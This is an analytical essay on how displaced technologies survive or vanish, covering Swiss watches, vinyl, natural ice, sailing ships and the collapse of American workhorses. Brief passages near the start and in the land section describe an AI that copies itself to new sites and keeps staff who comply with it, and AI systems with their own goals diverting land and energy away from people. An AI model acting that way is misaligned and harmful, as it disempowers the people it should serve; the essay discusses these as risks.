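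Lovelock traced his idea of cyborgs as a new kingdom of life to his work with the biologist Lynn Margulis, who argued that complex cells arose when simpler organisms merged. The best-known result is mitochondria, which release energy from food inside the cells of animals, plants and fungi, and which descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Rainey (2023) describes how the partnership probably began as a loose association between a bacterium and an archaeon, another kind of microbe. After a long period of conflict, one ended up inside the other and the two began to reproduce as a unit.

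The bacterium's descendants, mitochondria, have been successful in numbers, with hundreds or thousands of them in many human cells, but they are no longer independent. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, explains that the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus, which descends from the archaeon. Mitochondria can no longer live for long outside a cell.

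Paul Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg applied this history to people and AI in a 2025 paper. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarizes their proposal that the two might come to function as one "evolutionary individual", with AI as the information centre and people providing energy and reproduction. They see early signs in AI's influence on which partners and careers people choose, and in people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), they want people to steer the process so that humans keep their agency.

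In his 2026 paper, Rainey says that such a merger would require combinations of people and AI to reproduce and pass on their traits together. Relying on AI would not be enough. The merger could happen if every child received an AI system derived from the ones its parents had used. It could also happen if an AI held all of a company's routines and could be copied to new sites, where it recruited staff and kept those who complied with it. Natural selection would then favour the combinations that spread best, whichever partner was in charge. People would gain no advantage from having made the AI, and they could end up in an "essential but subordinate role".

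The weak point in the comparison is the word "essential". Mitochondria supply energy that most complex cells can't easily get in any other way. People would be a poor source of energy for machines. A person runs on about 100 watts of food, and growing that food takes far more land than producing the same energy with solar panels. Human reproduction would matter to the combination only if it still needed people. Rainey calls the analysis speculative. It explains how people might lose control within a partnership better than why the partnership would last.

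Hochberg does not find the prospect "necessarily threatening", because past losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But that stability belongs to the whole cell, and people would have feelings about their position, while a mitochondrion presumably has none.

Mitochondria can also become unnecessary. In 2016, biologists reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, has none. Its ancestors had them, but it lives almost without oxygen and gets its energy in another way. In most cells, mitochondria also help make certain iron and sulphur compounds that the cell needs to survive. *Monocercomonoides* makes these using genes its ancestors acquired from bacteria.

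## Do old technologies and industries die out or shrink into small markets?

People still make many tools that most of the world stopped needing long ago. They can also bring back an abandoned tool whenever somebody wants one, whereas *Monocercomonoides* can't choose to have mitochondria again. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, believes that no "species of technology" has ever gone extinct worldwide. If he is right, technologies survive stronger rivals far better than animals or plants do.

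### The search for an extinct technology

Kelly made his claim on American public radio, and the science journalist Robert Krulwich thought he could find a counterexample in half an hour. In KUNC's *Tools Never Die. Waddaya Mean, Never?* (2011), Krulwich says he tried carbon paper, engine parts for steam-powered cars, Paleolithic hammers and six pages of farm tools from an 1895 Montgomery Ward mail-order catalogue, and found that people were still making all of them.

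Krulwich then asked his listeners for help. Kelly's *Technologies Don't Go Extinct* describes the three suggestions Krulwich thought most promising. They were the corvus, a bridge with a spike that Roman sailors dropped onto enemy ships; ferrite memory cores, which early computers used to store data; and radium suppositories. Krulwich conceded after Kelly pointed to gangplanks, ferrite cores for uses other than computing, and modern devices for treating the rectum with radiation.

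Krulwich gave in too easily. A gangplank doesn't pin an enemy ship in place, and a ferrite core that isn't in a computer doesn't store data. By such a loose standard, sabre-toothed cats wouldn't count as extinct, because other cats are still alive. Kelly acknowledges that it may be "a game of semantics" whether his examples belong to the same species as Krulwich's.

Even with stricter matching, Kelly would be right most of the time, because one surviving maker is enough. If only one person in ten million takes up a craft, it still has about 800 practitioners worldwide. Somebody who learned to chip flint from a book last year counts as much as a factory, even if nobody had chipped flint for centuries before that. The claim can therefore be almost true, but we can infer very little from it about how large the surviving role is or whether it will last.

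In a passage from *What Technology Wants* that KUNC reprints, Kevin Kelly says that old technology is often obsolete but may still be in "small-time use". Some of his examples, such as oxcarts in Burma and hand spinning in Bolivia, come from places where many people can't afford the alternative. These uses may also be disappearing, only later than they did elsewhere. Vinyl records, which he also mentions, are more interesting because their buyers could easily afford to stream the music instead.

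### Retreating to the customers who stay

*'Old' Technology Responses to 'New' Technology Threats* (Adner and Snow, 2010) explains how an old product can keep customers like these. A firm that stays with an old technology can "race" by improving it to hold off the new one, or "retreat" by giving up most of the market and repositioning the product for people who still have a reason to prefer it. Retreat is possible because some customers love the old product while others merely put up with it. The two groups are hard to tell apart when both buy the same product, but the new product draws away the second group and leaves the first.

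The customers who stay with an old technology may have practical reasons. *Niche Markets for Obsolete Technologies* (Klein, 2009) gives Adner and Snow's example of one-way pagers, which stayed popular in hospitals because their low-powered signals work better around complex medical equipment and interfere with it less. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A new look at older technologies* adds the example of fountain pens, which survived the arrival of the ballpoint.

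A made-up example shows when a retreat makes sense. Suppose a firm spends £20 making each unit of an old product, plus £3,000 a year on its workshop, however little it sells. It has 900 ordinary customers who would pay up to £50 and 100 enthusiasts who would pay up to £120. It can't tell them apart, so it charges everyone £50 and makes a profit of 1,000 × £30 − £3,000 = £27,000 a year.

Now a new product appears that every customer values at £60, and its price p starts to fall. Each customer buys the product with the larger gap between its value to them and its price, and stays with the old one if the gaps are equal. The new product's gap is 60 − p. To keep the ordinary customers, the firm can charge at most 50 − (60 − p), which is p − 10. If it sells only to the enthusiasts, it can charge up to 120 − (60 − p), which is p + 60.

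| Price of the new product | Old product's price to keep everyone | Profit | Old product's price to keep only enthusiasts | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £60 | £50 | £27,000 | £120 | £7,000 |
| £45 | £35 | £12,000 | £105 | £5,500 |
| £35 | £25 | £2,000 | £95 | £4,500 |
| £10 | £0 | −£23,000 | £70 | £2,000 |

Cutting prices to keep every customer is the better choice until the new product's price falls to about £38. Below that, the firm does better to more than triple its own price and lose nine-tenths of its customers. Adner and Snow therefore treat retreat as a reasonable decision rather than a failure by managers. The position can also be very secure, since the enthusiasts would pay £60 for the old product even if the new one were free, and the firm would still make £1,000 a year.

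The old product's small market is much less secure if the new product gets better at what the enthusiasts care about. Suppose they come to value it at £100. When it costs £10, they will pay only £30 for the old product, which leaves the firm £1,000 to cover a workshop that costs £3,000. Similarly, a rival species becomes more dangerous to a weaker one when the overlap between them increases. Hospital pagers have come under this kind of pressure. In 2019 the British government told the National Health Service to stop using them for routine messages by the end of 2021, because phones and apps could do the job.

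An old technology can also appear to improve as it retreats into a smaller market. McGrath, a writer on business strategy, summarizes Snow's research on the "last gasp", the late improvement that old technologies often seem to show. The markets that the old technology serves badly switch first, so its average performance rises even if nobody improves it. In the example, the average customer values the old product at £57 before the ordinary customers leave and at £120 afterwards, though the product hasn't changed. Some of the improvement is real, since firms can concentrate on their remaining markets and borrow components from the new technology.

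### Swiss watches

Swiss mechanical watches are one of the most successful cases on record of an old technology surviving in a smaller market. A mechanical watch runs on a spring and gears, while a quartz watch counts the vibrations of a crystal. The Japanese company Seiko put the first quartz wristwatch on sale in 1969 for $1,250, about the price of a Toyota Corolla, according to Works in Progress' *The survival of Swiss watches*. By the end of the 1970s, Seiko had cut its prices to 2–3% of that. Quartz watches were then both cheaper and far more accurate than mechanical ones.

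Swiss watch production fell from 96 million in 1974 to 45 million in 1983. That year the historian David Landes published a history of mechanical watchmaking in which he said goodbye to the Swiss craftsmen and called quartz "bound to win out".

Landes was right about timekeeping, but the Swiss found other ways to sell watches. In 1983 the company that became the Swatch Group launched the Swatch, a cheap plastic quartz watch with 51 parts instead of the usual 91. People bought it as a fashion accessory. The Swatch helped the industry, but it used the rival technology and so did not directly help mechanical watches. By contrast, Jean-Claude Biver, a former Omega executive, and Jacques Piguet bought the dormant brand Blancpain in 1981 for 22,000 Swiss francs and promised that it would never make a quartz watch. Blancpain's sales reached nearly 9 million francs by 1985 and 56 million by 1991.

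Other companies followed Blancpain into luxury. Raffaelli (2013), in *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field*, traced the change through 700 advertisements that Swiss watch companies placed in trade magazines between 1970 and 2008. Before 1983, 44% of the advertisements described the watch as mechanical and 43% as quartz. The mechanical share was only 8% in 1984, but it rose to 63% by 1996 and 78% in 2006, when no advertisements mentioned quartz. The share of advertisements that gave the company's founding date also rose, from 5% before 1983 to 28% after 1990, and claims of status became more common.

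Raffaelli concludes that companies revived demand by changing what a mechanical watch meant, from a precise instrument to a luxury. Advertisements are good evidence of how companies presented their watches, but they can't show that the presentation caused the recovery. Buyers were also getting richer, especially in Asia, which received 53% of Swiss watch exports by about 2013, according to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry. That wealth would have raised sales of expensive watches somewhat regardless of the advertising.

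How complete the recovery looks depends heavily on what one counts.

| Measure | Before the collapse | During the collapse | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world watch exports by value | 55% | about 30% | 55% (2008) |
| Watches | 96 million made (1974) | 45 million made (1983) | 14.6 million exported (2025) |
| People employed | about 90,000 (1970) | just over 30,000 (1984) | 64,807 (2025) |

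By 2008 the Swiss had regained their old share of export value while making only about 2% of the world's watches. Mechanical watches made up a sixth of the 26.1 million they produced but brought in more than 70% of the money. Raffaelli gives an average export price of $2,612 for a Swiss mechanical watch, $211 for a Swiss quartz watch and $2 for a watch from China.

Employment in the Swiss watch industry recovered long after revenue did. The Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry (2005) reports that the workforce stayed around 33,000 from the mid-1980s until 1998 and passed 40,000 only in 2001. A watchmaker who lost a job in 1978 would have waited more than twenty years for employment in the industry to start growing again.

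The Swiss watch industry now has nearly three-quarters of the jobs it had in 1970, but sells about 15% as many watches as in 1974. It used to make roughly a thousand watches a year per employee and now exports about 225. Such a fall in productivity would be disastrous in most industries, but customers for luxury watches are paying partly for the hours of skilled work.

Swiss exports of mechanical watches have started to fall again. They dropped from 7.5 million in 2018 to 5.4 million in 2024, while their value rose from 16.3 billion to 21.2 billion francs, according to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports* (2025). The average export price rose from about 2,200 francs to nearly 4,000. Switzerland still exported more mechanical watches in 2024 than the industry made in 2008, so this is not yet a long decline, but the industry can't keep raising prices and losing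 customers forever.

The Swiss watch industry's total exports, including clocks and parts, fell by 1.7% in 2025 to 25.6 billion francs, according to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports in 2025*. The industry's workforce shrank by 835 people, its first fall since the pandemic. Insight Luxury's *The Swiss watch industry records its first decline in employment* (2025) reports that more than a quarter of companies had applied for short-time work, a scheme that lets them cut hours instead of jobs.

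The number of Swiss watches exported rose by 2.3% in the first half of 2026, which the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports in the first half of 2026* (2026) attributes mainly to mechanical watches with an export price below 500 francs. Exports from January to October were worth 21.9 billion francs, 3.4% more than a year earlier, according to the Swiss financial site cash's *Schweizer Uhrenexporte im Oktober weiterhin im Aufwärtstrend* (2026). That increase looks larger because a 39% American tariff had depressed exports from August 2025.

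### Records, ice and sailing ships

Vinyl records came much closer to disappearing than Swiss watches did. By the RIAA's count, American record companies shipped about 340 million LPs a year in the late 1970s but only about a million in 2006. By 2025, sales had recovered to 46.8 million records, about a seventh of the peak. Klein mentions music lovers who prefer the sound of vinyl.

The natural ice trade declined and did not recover. In the nineteenth century, workers sawed ice from frozen lakes and rivers in New England and Norway, packed it in sawdust and shipped it as far as India. By the end of the century, the American trade employed about 90,000 people. Factories that made ice by machine then took its customers, and by 1914 they were producing slightly more ice than the natural trade. Home refrigerators later took most of the household market from both.

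Factory ice was the same substance as lake ice and often cleaner, and people didn't care how their food and drinks were kept cold, so hardly anyone would pay extra for lake ice. Some people still cut natural ice for festivals, ice hotels and a few old-fashioned holiday camps. Kelly could count this as survival, but the trade no longer supplies the world's refrigeration.

Cargo sailing ships survived in a smaller market for decades. Early steamships burned so much coal that on long voyages the fuel took up space needed for cargo. Steamships therefore took over the short routes first, while sailing ships shifted to long voyages carrying cheap, bulky goods such as Australian grain and Chilean nitrate. Raffaelli cites 1971 work by the economic historian Knick Harley as evidence that adopting steamship components also kept sailing ships in use longer.

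Sailing ships could compete with steamships while steam engines burned a lot of coal, but engineers kept making the engines more efficient. The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, also shortened the route to Asia for steamships but was awkward for ships under sail. By the 1930s the largest remaining sailing fleet belonged to Gustaf Erikson, a shipowner from the Åland Islands in Finland, who bought old ships very cheaply and crewed them partly with young trainees. Two of these ships carried the last commercial cargoes of grain from Australia round Cape Horn in 1949. Hardly anyone had built a large sailing ship for cargo since the 1920s, so the trade relied on old ships that were not being replaced. It was slowly dying out, though for a long time it seemed to have survived in a reduced role.

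Sailing is thriving because people enjoy it. In recent years a few small companies have also carried coffee, wine and other goods under sail for customers who want to avoid the emissions from burning fuel. Any growth in that business will come from customers who care how their goods are shipped.

That kind of preference seems to be the main thing that separates the survivors from the rest. More accurate quartz watches and larger streaming libraries don't remove the reason to buy a mechanical watch or a record you can hold. A shipper who wants grain delivered cheaply has no such reason to use a sailing ship. A grain merchant who paid extra for sail out of affection would also lose business to merchants who didn't, whereas someone buying a watch for sentimental reasons only has to be able to afford it.

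This distinction is much easier to draw afterwards. In 1975 a mechanical watch, like a block of ice, seemed to be something people bought to do a job that a new technology did better. Makers had advertised precision for generations, and few people guessed how many customers would pay for gears once precision was almost free. Even Landes, who knew as much about the industry as anyone, did not predict this. Some people will prefer the old version of almost any product, so what matters is how many do and how much they will pay.

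### Leaving a shrinking industry

Even when enough customers remain to support one firm, competing firms may all lose money by sharing them. In the example, with the new product at £10, the old product's maker earns £50 above its running costs on each sale, so it needs 60 customers to pay for its £3,000 workshop. The 100 enthusiasts are more than enough for one firm, but if two identical firms share them equally, each has 50 customers and loses £500 a year. Both would be better off if one closed, but each would prefer the other to close.

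Kathryn Harrigan, a business scholar, studied American industries whose sales were falling, including vacuum tubes, cigars and rayon. In a 1983 Harvard Business Review article, *End-Game Strategies for Declining Industries*, she and Michael Porter described four choices for a firm in such an industry. It can try to become the leader, for instance by buying competitors and closing their surplus factories. It can withdraw to a niche. It can "harvest" the business by investing as little as possible and taking out cash. Or it can sell early, while buyers still think the business has a future.

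Harrigan and Porter argued that the best choice for a firm in a declining industry depends on whether pockets of lasting demand exist and on how easily competitors can leave. A factory full of specialized machines may be worth almost nothing to anyone else, so its owner keeps running it as long as sales cover wages and materials. Managers may also stay out of pride, or because closing would require large payments to workers. The harder it is for firms to leave, the longer prices stay too low for anyone to replace worn-out equipment. Two industries with the same number of customers can therefore decline differently, one in an orderly way and the other destructively, depending on how easily firms can leave.

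By the early 1980s, the two biggest Swiss watchmaking groups were technically insolvent and depended on emergency credit from a consortium of banks. The banks hired a consultant, Nicolas Hayek, who proposed merging the groups. The merged company concentrated production of movements, the working parts of watches, in a few large factories and made its brands use the same movements. Omega's range shrank from about 2,000 models in 1980 to 130.

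The industry recovered with far fewer companies, down from 1,600 in 1970 to 572 by about 2013. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described disused factories across western Switzerland and the ruin of many small workshops that had made parts for mechanical watches. The recovery also needed banks that were willing to wait, which a less important industry might not have had.

### When a niche ends suddenly

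A product with a loyal following can vanish suddenly because of fixed costs. If F is the yearly fixed cost, P the price and c the cost of making each item, a firm needs at least F/(P − c) customers. In the example, that is 3,000/(70 − 20) = 60, so the firm can lose 40 of its 100 enthusiasts and stay open. If it loses one more, the remaining 59 can no longer buy the product at that price. A biological population has a similar threshold, since a few scattered animals may fail to find mates, but a factory's threshold can be much higher.

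The threshold can also rise while demand stays the same. Suppose the firm's only supplier of springs closes because the supplier's other customers have gone. Making springs in-house would raise the firm's fixed costs by £2,500 a year, to £5,500. Its 100 enthusiasts still bring in only £5,000 above running costs, so the firm closes.

Video cassette recorders shrank to a small market before production apparently ended. Funai, the Japanese company thought to be the last manufacturer, once sold about 15 million a year. In 2015 it still sold 750,000, a large number for a niche product, but it stopped making them in 2016, citing falling sales and difficulty obtaining parts. A recorder needs precision components that are cheap only when factories make them in very large numbers.

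Kodachrome, a colour film that Kodak introduced in 1935, ended even more abruptly. Photographers couldn't develop it at home because the process was complicated and needed special chemicals. Kodak stopped making the film in 2009, and the last laboratory that processed it, in Kansas, stopped accepting rolls at the end of 2010. After that, photographers had no way to get colour pictures from any rolls they had left.

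Vinyl has come close to a similar bottleneck. Most records start as a groove that an engineer cuts into a lacquer-coated disc, and by 2020 only two companies in the world made these discs. That February, a fire destroyed the American company's factory. Some plants could cut grooves into copper instead, but losing the Japanese supplier too would have caused serious trouble for an industry with millions of customers. Guitarists who like tube amplifiers also depend on few suppliers, as most of the tubes they need come from a handful of factories in Russia, Slovakia and China.

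Growth can reverse the process. For years, record plants relied on pressing machines from the 1970s and earlier, which mechanics kept running with parts from scrapped ones. Once sales had risen for long enough, several firms began building new presses. The old machines had kept the industry going while it was too small to justify new ones. A product with no durable equipment wouldn't have that advantage.

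A small product can also share its fixed costs with a large one. Hayek thought this was essential. He argued that a country that stops making everyday versions of a product will eventually lose the ability to make luxury versions too. Biver believed the Swiss should give up the mass market and concentrate on handmade watches. The history doesn't show who was right, because the industry did both. Raffaelli thinks the success of the Swatch gave companies the money and confidence to invest in mechanical watches again, but Blancpain was growing quickly without selling any quartz watches.

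Hayek's theory may soon get a better test, because Swiss exports of electronic watches fell from 16.2 million in 2018 to fewer than 10 million in 2024. If he was right, the makers of expensive mechanical watches should eventually find it harder to get parts and trained workers. If they don't, luxury watchmaking may be able to support itself.

### How often do old products find a niche?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often displaced products keep a lasting market. Most of the research follows well-known cases chosen for their interesting outcomes. Raffaelli picked Swiss watches because they recovered. Harrigan's industries are a better guide to decline, since some did badly, but she chose them to compare firms' strategies, not to estimate how many products survive.

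Krulwich's 1895 Montgomery Ward catalogue is the closest thing to a proper sample in his argument with Kelly. It was compiled before anyone could know which tools would last, so it largely avoids survivorship bias. People still made every tool on six of its pages, which is impressive. But farm tools are simple, many farmers still work by hand, and one small workshop was enough to count as survival. A list of office machines from 1960 would probably have fewer survivors, because most of them needed factories and a steady supply of special parts.

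The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn assembled figures on the use of more than a hundred technologies in over 150 countries since 1800. Their data can show how far the use of an old technology fell after a new one arrived, and whether it then levelled off. But they concentrated on major technologies that left good statistics, so the thousands of minor products that came and went are mostly missing.

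A better study would need a complete list of products, which could come from an old catalogue or industrial census. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as survival before looking at the results. If one remaining maker were enough, Kelly would probably be right about nearly everything on the list. If a product had to keep a tenth of its peak sales, vinyl would count as surviving today but not in any year from the early 1990s to the late 2010s.

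## Why did horses keep their work for so long and then lose it?

Horses are much better documented than most old products. American census-takers began counting horses and mules on farms in 1840, long before petrol tractors were sold, and continued until few of the animals had any work left. The totals below come from USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a table in the 1959 farm census. The last column divides each total by the human population.

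| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | For every 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 million | 25 |
| 1870 | 8.3 million | 21 |
| 1900 | 21.6 million | 28 |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 24 |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 15 |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 5 |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | 2 |

The number of horses and mules grew about as fast as the human population for eighty years, while railways spread across the continent. It then fell by almost 90% in four decades.

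### Railways made more work for horses

Railways did destroy some of the work horses did. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, before the railway opened, and by 1833 there was one.

But trains only ran between stations. Passengers and goods still had to get to and from the station, and cheap rail travel meant many more of both. Steam engines were too heavy and expensive to deliver a parcel or a few sacks of coal to somebody's door, so horses made these short journeys. The historian Matthew Lowenstein, who has written a paper comparing horses with people under AI, says that the added short journeys more than made up for the long ones that horses lost.

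American cities filled with horses as a result. The number of teamsters, who drove teams of horses, tripled from just over 120,000 in 1870 to 368,000 in 1890, according to Microsoft. The country's population grew by about 60% over the same period. In Freakonomics Radio's *The Ultimate Dance Partner* (2025), the historian Ann Greene says Philadelphia had about 500 horses per square mile in 1900. Streetcar companies kept hundreds in multi-storey stables, and department stores used them for deliveries. When a horse flu spread through the country in 1872, traffic stopped for several days in one city after another, and some people harnessed themselves to fire engines because the horses were too ill to pull them.

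New equipment also helped each horse do more. A horse could pull roughly fifty times as much in a canal boat as in a cart on the road. By the early twentieth century, breeders had also made farm horses heavier and stronger than their ancestors.

Some people predicted that canals, railways or even bicycles would make horses unnecessary. Lowenstein points out that they were right in the long run, but they underestimated how many different jobs a machine would have to do before it could replace horses. They also overlooked how much new work a growing economy would create for horses in the meantime.

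### Engines took over one job at a time

Horses lost their city jobs first. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates that the number of American horses living off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. RethinkX's *What do you mean by this time we are the horses?* (2026) argues that the outcome was effectively decided as soon as factories began mass-producing cars. That describes cities fairly well, because cars and lorries could do most of what horses did there. It fits farms less well, because a car can't plough and early tractors could do only part of a horse's work.

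The first petrol tractors were enormous machines modelled on steam ploughs. They could break up a field, but they couldn't weed between rows of growing plants or drive the machinery they towed. Engineers removed these limits over about thirty years. The Bull tractor of 1913 was small enough to turn easily, and Henry Ford began mass-producing the Fordson in 1917. The Farmall of 1924 could work among growing crops, and it had a power take-off, a shaft that drives a towed machine from the tractor's engine. Rubber tyres, which one manufacturer introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling loads, and within six years 95% of new American tractors had them.

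Farmers often kept horses for the jobs their tractor couldn't do. In 1940, 53% of American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, 19% had both, and fewer than 5% had only a tractor. Far more farms had horses than tractors, but one tractor could pull as much as several horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that tractors supplied 65% of the pulling power on farms in 1940, up from 11% in 1920. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses for anything. By 1960, the tractors' share of pulling power was 97%.

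### Breeders gave up first

A horse can work for well over a decade, so the number of horses at any time depends heavily on how many foals breeders produced years earlier. To study breeding, Olmstead and Rhode divided the price of a grown horse by the cost of raising a colt. This ratio is similar to Tobin's q, which economists use for factories and equipment. Breeding pays when the ratio is above one, but when it is below one, a farmer who needs a horse can buy a grown one for less than the cost of raising a colt.

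The inflation-adjusted price of a grown horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Breeders responded quickly. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10% fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts, relative to the herd, by about 7–9%. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the population. The average age of working animals rose from about nine years in 1923 to more than twelve and a half in 1935.

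By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15–30% of the pulling power that farmers added each year. Farms still had nearly 19 million horses and mules in 1930, but this stock was wearing out without being renewed, like Gustaf Erikson's sailing ships.

This also explains why people killed fewer horses during the decline than one might expect. About 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from farms in 1940, and only 19,000, or 6%, went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. The share rose later but never reached half. These figures leave out animals killed elsewhere, so the true share killed was higher. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, which Olmstead and Rhode attribute partly to affection. The population fell mainly because breeders produced too few foals to replace the animals that died.

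### How fast was the collapse?

Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, revived the comparison between horses and people in a short essay in December 2025. He argued that engines improved steadily for two centuries with little effect on horses, and that 90% of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950. He hoped people would get two decades, as horses did, but he was watching AI take over his own job and expected much less time.

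The farm census doesn't support Jones's dates. The number of horses and mules on farms fell by 60% between 1930 and 1950, or by 67% when measured per person, as in Jones's chart. Leaving out mules doesn't bring the fall to 90% either. Olmstead and Rhode report that 39% of farms still had horses in 1950. That is more than two million farms, so there were more than two million horses. A 90% fall would have left at most 1.9 million, even if the 1930 total had included no mules.

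Jones also says that 93% of the 25 million horses alive in 1920 were soon gone. Census figures show almost exactly that decline in horses and mules per person by 1959, but it took about four decades instead of two.

Most other figures agree once the dates and definitions match. The farm count fell by 70% between 1920 and 1950 and by 88% between 1920 and 1959, so the common claim of an 85% fall by 1960 is close. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) starts from 27.3 million in 1920, which matches the farm count plus the 2.1 million animals elsewhere. Olmstead and Rhode use a different series of estimates, which gives a peak of 26.7 million on farms in 1918.

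The slower timetable weakens Jones's warning less than it might seem. The decline of horses took four decades partly because an existing horse is worth keeping for years after it has stopped being worth breeding. Breeders' decisions changed much faster, mostly within the ten years after 1915. His picture of engines suddenly overtaking horses is less accurate. Engines became better at ploughing, then at weeding between rows, then at hauling, and each step needed its own inventions.

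### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

Comparative advantage, a common reason for thinking that people will always have work even if machines are better at everything, also applied to horses.

Suppose that in a day a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, and the horse gives up only 5. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

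A farmer with one horse and one tractor has to plough three acres a day and can sell any hauling the two do in the time left. The farmer can organise the work in three ways.

| Arrangement | Tractor's day | Hauling to sell |
|---|---|---|
| No horse | Ploughs 3 acres, then hauls | 20 ton-miles |
| Horse hauls | Ploughs 3 acres, then hauls | 25 ton-miles |
| Horse ploughs 1 acre | Ploughs 2 acres, then hauls | 30 ton-miles |

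A horse can be worth keeping even when a tractor ploughs better. If the horse ploughs, the tractor is free to haul an extra 10 ton-miles a day, twice what the horse would add by hauling. If hauling sells for 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse is worth $1 a day to the farmer. If its upkeep is 60 cents a day, the farmer gains 40 cents a day by keeping it.

Suppose tractors become cheaper and the price of hauling falls to 3 cents per ton-mile. The horse can still plough an acre a day, the tractor still gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, and the horse still has a comparative advantage in ploughing. But those 10 ton-miles now sell for 30 cents. If the horse's upkeep still costs 60 cents a day, the farmer loses 30 cents every day it works. Comparative advantage determines which job the horse should do, but that job can still be worth less than the horse's upkeep.

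If anyone can buy another tractor, and owning and running one costs T a day, competition will push the price of a ton-mile down towards T/50. The horse's 10 ton-miles a day are then worth T/5, because a tractor can do the same work in a fifth of a day. The horse keeps its work only if its upkeep costs less than a fifth of what the tractor costs. In the example, T fell from $5 to $1.50, so the value of the horse's daily work fell from $1 to 30 cents. If tractors are scarce, hauling can stay more expensive than this and the horse can last longer.

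A better tractor can make the horse's work more valuable. If a new tractor could haul 100 ton-miles rather than 50 but still plough only 5 acres, each acre the horse ploughed would free the tractor to haul 20 ton-miles instead of 10. If the price of hauling stayed the same, the horse's ploughing would be worth twice as much. Railways helped horses in a similar way, by making the long part of a journey cheap while horses still did the short part. The horse's work loses value when the machine becomes cheaper at the job the horse does best.

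### Didn't feed become cheaper too?

Tractors lowered both the value of a horse's work and the cost of keeping one. Farmers no longer needed oats and hay for the horses they had sold, and tractors helped the remaining farmland produce more. If feed became cheaper as fast as ploughing and hauling did, it might seem that horses should have remained worth keeping.

Cheaper feed didn't make the horse worth keeping, because feed is only part of the cost. Suppose that 40 of the 60 cents a day goes on feed and 20 on stabling, shoeing and the farmer's time. If the price of feed falls by 70%, as the price of hauling did, feed costs 12 cents and the total is 32 cents. The horse still earns only 30 cents, so the farmer loses 2 cents a day instead of 30. If both prices kept falling, the loss would grow again, towards the 20 cents spent on everything other than feed.

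The time farmers spent caring for horses was a large cost. American farmers spent 792 million hours looking after horses and mules in 1944, or roughly 65 hours per animal, according to figures that Olmstead and Rhode cite. Unlike tractors, the animals had to be fed even on days they didn't work. Farm wages were also rising steeply, which made those hours more expensive.

Cheaper feed and cheaper horses did delay the change, especially in the South. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, yet horse prices had already halved since 1920 because farms and cities elsewhere were getting rid of their animals. Some Caterpillar dealers in California took horses in part exchange and shipped them to the South. Southern farmers could therefore buy horses very cheaply just as tractors suited to cotton were coming onto the market. These low prices kept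 horses in work, but they also made breeding unprofitable.

### Affection and the price of land

The price of feed could also fall only so far, because the land that grew it had other uses. A working horse needed about three acres of cropland a year. In 1915 American horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres of cropland, and those on farms also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture. By 1960 the cropland used to feed them had fallen to 5 million acres. Farmers used the freed cropland to grow food and fibre for people, and most of the pasture went to cattle.

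Lowenstein bases his main argument on this land. People were fond of horses and still are, he says, but not fond enough to set aside so much land for them permanently once machines could do the work. Each farmer only had to notice that a field used to grow oats for the horse could grow wheat to sell instead.

Lowenstein thinks people could be in the same position if AI systems had goals of their own that didn't specifically include human welfare. The land and energy that kept people alive would serve those goals better in other uses. Trade wouldn't help if people's work was worth less than their upkeep, as happened to the horse in the example. He doesn't expect competition between AI systems to help either. He wants governments and companies to slow the development of advanced AI dramatically or stop it.

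The history supports the first part of his argument well, but it also shows that affection can do more than one might expect. Affection did little to keep breeders producing workhorses, because breeding was a business, but it saved many old horses from slaughter and now supports millions of animals whose owners can afford them. A farmer in 1925 had to make a living from the land that fed the horse, while someone with a good salary today can rent a paddock and keep a horse as a hobby. Whether such affection could protect people depends on whether AI systems would have any, and on whether people would still own the land.

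### What horses do now

The United States had 6.65 million horses in the latest national count, the American Horse Council's 2023 *Economic impact study*. This is about a quarter of the peak, though the council includes horses in private stables and riding schools that the farm census leaves out.

Only about half a million of these horses do traditional work such as herding cattle, pulling carriages or carrying police officers, according to Freakonomics Radio. DeLong's *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey, who gives a figure of 700,000 for 2015. Both figures are about 2–3% of the number of working horses a century ago. Amish communities, which limit their use of modern machinery for religious reasons, still rely on some of these working horses for transport.

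Most of the others are kept for people's enjoyment. About three million are used for riding lessons, trail rides and other recreation, more than a million compete, and about a million race. Engines don't threaten these jobs because customers are paying to ride or watch a horse.

The animals that fill these roles are often not the kinds that lost their jobs, and horses as a species did much better than their working breeds. Breeders registered about 2,000 Thoroughbred foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024). The foundation contrasts this with mules and donkeys, which had been valued for work and had no comparable role in sport.

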